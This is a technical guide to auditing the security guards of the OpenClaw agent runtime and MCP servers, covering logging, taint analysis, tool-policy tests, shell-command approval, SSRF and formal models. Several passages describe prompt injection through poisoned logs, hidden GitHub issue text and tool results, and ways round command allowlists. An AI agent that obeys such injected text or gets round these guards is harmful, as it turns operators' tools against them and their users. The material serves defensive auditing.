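
The last report concerns the guard on the `gateway` tool. It qualified because, according to the GitHub Advisory Database, that guard is the explicit boundary between the model and the operator.

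A written policy can reduce false alarms. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI review of curl, a download tool. The model traced a flaw that required the user to run curl with an attacker's settings, and filed it as a quality bug because curl's policy excluded such cases. The article reports that the review produced less noise than comparable reviews of projects without a policy.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ran an automated scanner on OpenClaw and got 680 findings. The scanner's triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they concerned privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives to extensions. Of the other 65, it marked 31 as confirmed and left 34 for manual review. The 615 may still matter to some operators, because a plugin runs inside the gateway's process with extensive access, which is acceptable only if the operator trusts its author.

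The strongest objection to triage by trust model is that people may rely on a boundary the project never promised. For example, a company may give each employee a separate session and assume those sessions are private. In February, GitHub's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) classified a related problem as a medium-severity vulnerability, because agents in some shared deployments could reach more sessions than their operators intended. OpenClaw's July guide described a default that limited an agent to its current session and those it had started. According to the current trust model, an unsandboxed agent can reach every session on the gateway, and OpenClaw closes reports about this as intended behaviour.

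That design is a legitimate choice, but an operator who relied on the narrower default may have lost it in an update without changing anything. The audit gives only an informational notice for an ordinary installation with several agents, but raises a warning if it detects signs of different trust levels. Anyone who needs the limit should set `tools.sessions.visibility` explicitly and test it after each update.

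An auditor should decide separately whether a behaviour violates OpenClaw's security guarantees and whether it breaks a promise her company has made to its users. If it breaks only the company's promise, she has no OpenClaw vulnerability to report, but she still has to separate the users from one another.

### The logs an investigation needs

If someone may have misused an agent, the investigator has to reconstruct who sent the request, what input the model received, which tool calls it made and who approved them. OpenClaw's gateway log records errors, web addresses and summaries of tool use, while the session transcripts contain messages and tool output. The approval ID links a command to the decision that allowed it. The investigator also needs to know the installed version and any recent configuration changes.

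OpenClaw advises operators to stop the gateway, close its outside access, replace exposed secrets and then examine the records. Copying the records immediately after stopping the gateway is better, because changing the settings can destroy evidence of what they were during the incident. The copy should include the whole state folder, since newer versions keep some agent data in a database instead of the older text files. By default, the gateway log is in `/tmp`, which many systems clear when they restart.

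An agent with an unsandboxed shell may be able to edit its own logs, so an organisation should regularly send copies to a machine the agent can't reach. The copies need protection too, because they may contain passwords or private messages. OpenClaw redacts sensitive tool data by default, and operators can add patterns for their own secrets. In July, `--fix` restored this redaction if someone had turned it off, but that repair isn't on the current list, so an auditor should check the setting herself.

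Deleting old transcripts leaves less for a thief to read, but it also removes evidence an investigator may need. The practice could keep transcripts for a fixed period, long enough to notice an incident, then delete both the originals and the copies.

### When the agent reads its own logs

OpenClaw version 2026.2.13 fixed a log-injection flaw in the gateway. When a connection closed before the client had authenticated, earlier versions logged some of its request headers, including Origin and User-Agent, without sanitizing or truncating them. Kerkhofs (2026) confirmed in *Log poisoning in AI agents* that an unauthenticated client could add nearly 15 KB of text to the log this way.

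On an ordinary server, header text logged from a refused connection can mislead a person who reads the log, for example if a line break makes part of a header look like a separate entry. An agent that reads the log to diagnose a fault may also follow the text as an instruction. The sender doesn't need permission to message the agent, because the text is logged even though the connection is refused.

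In Kerkhofs's test, OpenClaw recognised the injected text, raised an alert and refused to act on it. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity and notes that the impact is limited if no model or other automated system reads the logs. That rating is reasonable, though one refusal doesn't show how often a model would resist injected text.

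The repair removes control and formatting characters from the recorded headers and limits their length. This makes forged log entries harder to write, but a short instruction in plain English can still fit. Logs also contain text from other outside sources, such as web addresses and error messages, so GitHub advises treating logs as untrusted input even after the update.

ClawKeeper's scheduled self-audit creates a similar risk, because the agent summarises its recent interactions, including messages from attackers. An operator who wants a model to examine logs should use a separate agent without a shell, network access or the ability to change settings. A person should compare that agent's conclusions with the log entries before acting on them.

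## Auditing the code of each guard

An operator's trial requests test a guard only on the cases she thinks of. Someone with the source code can also look for untried code paths. OpenClaw has had features that never called a guard and guards that returned the wrong result, so a reviewer needs to trace the code paths and then test the guards' decisions.

### Tracing paths to dangerous operations

The reviewer first lists the entry points, where outside data reaches the program. In an agent runtime, these include gateway methods, web routes, webhooks, chat commands and tool calls. She then lists the dangerous operations, such as starting a process, opening a network connection or changing a setting. Finally, she follows the function calls from the entry points to these operations and notes where each path passes through a guard.

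A call graph G shows which functions call which others. Let S be the entry points, K the functions that perform a dangerous operation, and C the functions that run the guard first and stop if it refuses. No path avoids the guard if:

Reach(S, G \ C) ∩ K = ∅

The reviewer removes the guarded functions from the graph and checks whether anything dangerous is still reachable from an entry point. Each remaining path is either a missing check or an exception that someone should be able to justify.

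The test has two weaknesses. The graph can miss a call when a program chooses a function by name at run time, because that call isn't visible in the source. A guard may also check one value while the operation uses another, as when code checks a URL and then follows a redirect, so the reviewer has to trace the value as well as the calls.

An audit that searches for only one way of registering tools would miss many entry points. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined tool registration in 200 MCP server projects. Of the 100 Python projects, 54 used a direct declaration, but 44 of the 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects sent calls through a general protocol handler. Client programs that connect to MCP servers need the same review. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a client flaw in which unescaped text from an API description led to command injection.

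Hou and colleagues also trace data in the opposite direction, from outside content to a tool's result. In one Kubernetes management server, text from a container's log could reach the model this way and influence a later tool call. A reviewer should treat any tool that returns outside text as an entry point for prompt injection.

### What automated tracing found in MCP servers

Taint analysis automates much of this work by marking outside data as tainted and following it through assignments and function calls. MCP-BiFlow, by Hou and colleagues, first finds the code that handles each MCP tool. It then searches forward from the tainted data and backward from the dangerous operations, and keeps the paths that both searches find. It drops paths blocked by an effective guard, and uses a language model only when the code is ambiguous.

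MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, compared with 11 for MCPScan, 10 for Snyk Code, eight for Semgrep and one for CodeQL. CodeQL's result reflects its default rules, which don't recognise MCP tools. Sun and colleagues built the first stage of their scanner, VIPER-MCP, on CodeQL by writing 1,232 lines of their own queries. A team that already uses an analyser like CodeQL may gain more by adding rules that describe its runtime's entry points and guards than by switching to another tool.

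Finding known flaws is easier than checking which newly reported ones are real. MCP-BiFlow flagged 549 groups of suspected flaws in 15,452 repositories. Hou and colleagues rejected 216 of these groups at the first review. In 122 of the rejected groups, the user's input didn't control where the request went, and in 53 the destination was fixed or came from the configuration. Further review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Their benchmark contained only vulnerable cases, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate.

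Sun and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

VIPER-MCP avoided false alarms by confirming each suspected flaw at run time. Its miss rate looks better than it should, however, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. It also doesn't look for authentication or logic flaws, which account for many of OpenClaw's advisories.

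### Authentication: a matrix of requests

For authentication, the reviewer can test combinations of caller, credential, origin and method. Six callers, six credentials, three origins and 100 methods make 10,800 combinations, which a script can send to a test gateway. The table gives some examples.

| Caller | Credential | Origin | Method | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tool on the gateway's machine | Valid token | None | Read status | Accept |
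| Web page on the same machine | Valid token | Unlisted | Read status | Refuse |
| Another machine | None | None | Basic health check | Accept |
| Another machine | None | None | Read status | Refuse |
| Local proxy forwarding a stranger's request | None | None | Read status | Refuse |
| Paired phone | Device token with read scope | None | Change configuration | Refuse |
| Paired phone | Revoked device token | None | Read status | Refuse |

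The expected results must come from the written access rules. If the reviewer copies these results from the gateway's current behaviour, the matrix will record existing flaws as correct. The script should take its list of methods from the source code and fail if any method has no expected result, so that a developer who adds a method has to decide who may call it.

After each refusal, the script should also check that nothing changed, because a handler may act before it returns an error. Repeated wrong credentials will trigger the gateway's lockout, so the reviewer should turn off the attempt limit while running the matrix and test that limit separately.

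These tests need a running gateway. *Exposed by Design* (2026) fully tested 414 of 640 confirmed internet-facing MCP servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received GitHub advisory numbers. It argues that source analysis cannot show whether a deployed server enforces its access rules. That is true where enforcement depends on settings or proxies, but reading the code can still reveal a method with no access check.

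### Tool policy: properties and generated tests

An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether denying the shell removes it. A property test states a rule that should hold for every input, then generates inputs in search of an exception. Let T(A, D) be the set of tools that a policy permits with allowlist A and denylist D. Two useful properties are:

1. No denied tool is permitted: T(A, D) ∩ D = ∅
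2. Adding a denial never grants access: T(A, D ∪ {x}) ⊆ T(A, D) for every tool x

The following function contains a deliberate bug. If the operator has set no allowlist, which the function represents as an empty set, it should permit every tool she hasn't denied.

```python
def permitted(tools, allow, deny):
    allow = allow - deny
    if not allow:
        return tools - deny
    return tools & allow
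```

This test tries every combination of lists, where `subsets` returns all the subsets of a set:

```python
tools = {"read", "write", "exec"}

for allow in subsets(tools):
    for deny in subsets(tools):
        before = permitted(tools, allow, deny)
        assert not (before & deny)       # property 1
        for x in tools:
            after = permitted(tools, allow, deny | {x})
            assert after <= before       # property 2
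```

Property 1 holds in all 64 combinations of lists. Property 2 fails in 15 of 192 cases, the simplest of which has an allowlist containing only `read`. With no denials, the agent can read files and do nothing else. If the operator then denies `read`, the function removes it from the allowlist and treats the resulting empty list as if no allowlist had been set. The agent loses `read` but gains `write` and `exec`.

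A test that only checked whether `read` had disappeared would pass. The repair is to decide whether an allowlist exists before subtracting the denials:

```python
def permitted(tools, allow, deny):
    base = tools & allow if allow else tools
    return base - deny
```

Three tools are enough to expose the fault, and with so few the test can try every case. With 30 tools and lists chosen by coin flips, only about one case in 17,000 would violate property 2, so a short random test would probably miss the fault.

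A violation isn't always a programming error. Property 2 would flag OpenClaw's rules about message senders, because adding a denial for one agent can cancel a different global denial. The developers would have to decide whether to change this behaviour or keep it as a documented exception.

### Command approval: comparing the guard with the shell

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* suggests an order for auditing command execution. The security company's reviewers first identify the commands that run without approval and how the runtime executes them, then read the code that handles each tool to check how it passes the model's arguments to the program. As a defense, Trail of Bits prefers a sandbox. Its second choice is a separate handler for each tool that validates the input and starts the program without a shell. It considers a list of "safe" commands without a sandbox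 fundamentally flawed, and recommends logging every command.

If the runtime does use a shell, differential testing can show where the guard and the shell read the same text differently:

1. Create a disposable container with no network access and no real data.
2. Replace the programs in it with stand-ins that record their arguments and exit.
3. Generate command lines from ordinary words, spaces, quotation marks, escapes, wildcards and variables.
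4. Give each line to the guard, and record the programs and arguments it finds.
5. If the guard allows the line, run it in the shell and compare the two records.

For the developer's command `grep -c "TODO; later" "meeting notes.txt"`, the stand-in for `grep` should record three arguments. If the guard allows a line but parses it into different arguments from those recorded, the guard has a flaw, even if that line is harmless. Refusing a line that the guard could have parsed correctly is inconvenient for the user but doesn't weaken security.

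The guard and the shell must have access to the same files and variables, or the comparison will show differences caused by the test itself. Stand-in programs miss commands built into the shell, such as `cd`, and can miss programs called by full path. Recording the system calls that start programs catches those called by full path, and the reviewer can check built-in commands by comparing the shell's state before and after they run.

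The guard and the program can receive the same argument list but interpret it differently, as in OpenClaw's flaw with abbreviated options. The reviewer therefore also has to test each option in the guard's rules against the installed version of the program.

### SSRF: a test network

To test SSRF protection, the reviewer needs a DNS server for a test domain, a web server that can send redirects, and an internal listener that records every connection. The web server needs an address that the guard treats as public, so the reviewer can either rent a machine or assign such an address inside an isolated network.

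| Test | What the test servers do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | The name leads to the web server. | The page arrives. |
| Private address | The name leads to the listener. | The listener records nothing. |
| Mixed addresses | The name leads to both. | The listener records nothing. |
| Changed address | The first lookup gives the web server, and later ones give the listener. | The page arrives, and the listener records nothing. |
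| Redirect | The web server redirects to the listener. | The listener records nothing. |
| Failed lookup | The DNS server doesn't answer. | The request fails before the deadline. |

The listener's record is better evidence than an error message, because the runtime may have connected before reporting the error. The ordinary page is there to catch a broken set-up, because if no request can succeed, the runtime will appear to pass most of the other tests.

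The DNS server's log can also reveal missing DNS pinning. If the runtime looks up the name again just before it connects, it probably isn't using the address it checked. The records should expire immediately so that a cached answer doesn't hide the second lookup. Separate queries for a name's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses are normal and don't count as a second lookup.

The reviewer should repeat the tests for every feature that makes requests, including attachments, browser actions and extensions, because some may not call the guard.

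### Reviewing a patch

When developers fix a flaw, the reviewer should describe its cause generally enough to check for it in other files. The Nextcloud Talk and Telegram flaws arose because an adapter compared the allowlist with a name the user could change, so the reviewer can search every other adapter for the same comparison.

That search is still worthwhile in OpenClaw. OpenClaw lists eight adapters, including those for Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams, that have a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, which it advises leaving off in production. A reviewer can easily find this exception in the code by its name, then check that the code doesn't compare names anywhere else.

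The patch also needs a regression test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. It should be run on both versions, because a test with a set-up mistake may pass on the old code too. The test should cover the cause as well as the reported example. For the name flaws, it could change every field a user can edit and check that none grants access.

Existing tests can require flawed behavior, as the Telegram username test did until the patch reversed its expected result. A developer who had removed username matching earlier would have seen the old test fail, and might have restored the flaw to make the test pass. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar problem in the sandbox code, where a test fixture mounted Docker's control socket in the container.

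The reviewer should therefore read every test that expects access and check what entitles the caller to that access. She can also remove a guard from a copy of the code and run the tests. If they all still pass, they would not detect a developer removing the guard by accident.

### Lessons from penetration tests

Component tests can all pass while the developers' assumptions about the whole system are wrong. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary products in 2025. One was an assistant that diagnosed and repaired bugs reported on GitHub, and the other was a service for building chatbots that use tools. In both tests, the researchers eventually ran their own commands on the hosting platform.

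The researchers asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The table compares the answers for the GitHub assistant with the findings.

| What the developers relied on | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A repository owner who tags an issue for the assistant consents to everything it then does. | GitHub's display could hide text that the model still received. |
| The assistant can run only listed commands, without certain banned options. | Some listed programs could start other programs through features that the developers hadn't banned. |
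| The cloud platform already hosts other applications securely. | Its monitoring ignored the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service. |

Someone who could only open an issue could exploit the GitHub assistant once an owner tagged that issue. A reviewer should therefore start with the person with the least authority and trace what that person's text can influence. The reviewer should also compare the text an approver sees with the text the model receives, because approval offers little protection if they differ.

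The chatbot service let users run Python code by design, so the fault was in the container that ran it. The container could connect to any outside address and held internal certificates. Its storage persisted between sessions, so one user might find another's files. A debugging page ran custom tools without calling the model, so the service could not rely on the model to refuse harmful requests there.

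One team's tests of two products show that a company's internal review can miss basic faults, but they can't show how common these faults are. Eykholt and colleagues had access to the GitHub assistant's source code, which they say sped up the work but wasn't necessary for the attacks.

### OpenClaw's formal models

OpenClaw also has formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of parts of the runtime. They are written in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC checks every state a model can reach within set limits and reports any that breaks a stated rule.

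This method is good at finding timing errors. Suppose the gateway allows three pending pairing requests and already has two. If two more arrive together, the gateway may check the count for both before adding either, which leaves four pending. An ordinary test might never hit that timing, but TLC tries every order of the steps. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes a model that checks and updates the count in a single step, which should pass, and a deliberately faulty version that separates the two, which should fail. That failure confirms that the model can detect the error.

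Other models cover gateway exposure, approval of commands on nodes, the rule that the bot waits for a mention in groups, and the separation of different people's conversations. A command on a node must be permitted and, where the operator has configured it, must also have a live approval that nobody can reuse. The published list has no claims about how the guard parses shell commands or how SSRF protection classifies addresses, two areas where OpenClaw has had many flaws. Eykholt and colleagues say formal verification also covers browsers and the file system, but the list has no claims about either.

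The OpenClaw project acknowledges that the models do not verify its TypeScript code and can diverge from it. For example, a model might treat approval as one reliable step while the gateway accepts a forged approval field, as it once did. TLC would find no error in the model, but the gateway would still be vulnerable.

vignesh07, in *clawdbot-formal-models*, describes a script that copied only the names and groups of tools from OpenClaw's policy file into the models' repository. This was the only documented automatic link between the models and the code. A check that would fail when the copy became outdated was planned but not yet in place.

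Outsiders can no longer run the models, because the repository isn't publicly reachable. An earlier version of OpenClaw's page described a machine-checked argument for its security policy as a goal. The current version says the models provide one for specific paths. Until readers can run the models again, OpenClaw's claims are more useful as a specification than as evidence.

A reviewer can turn that specification into tests of the real gateway, such as sending many pairing requests at once and counting how many remain pending, or trying to use one approval twice. These tests cover far fewer cases than TLC, but they run the code that operators install.
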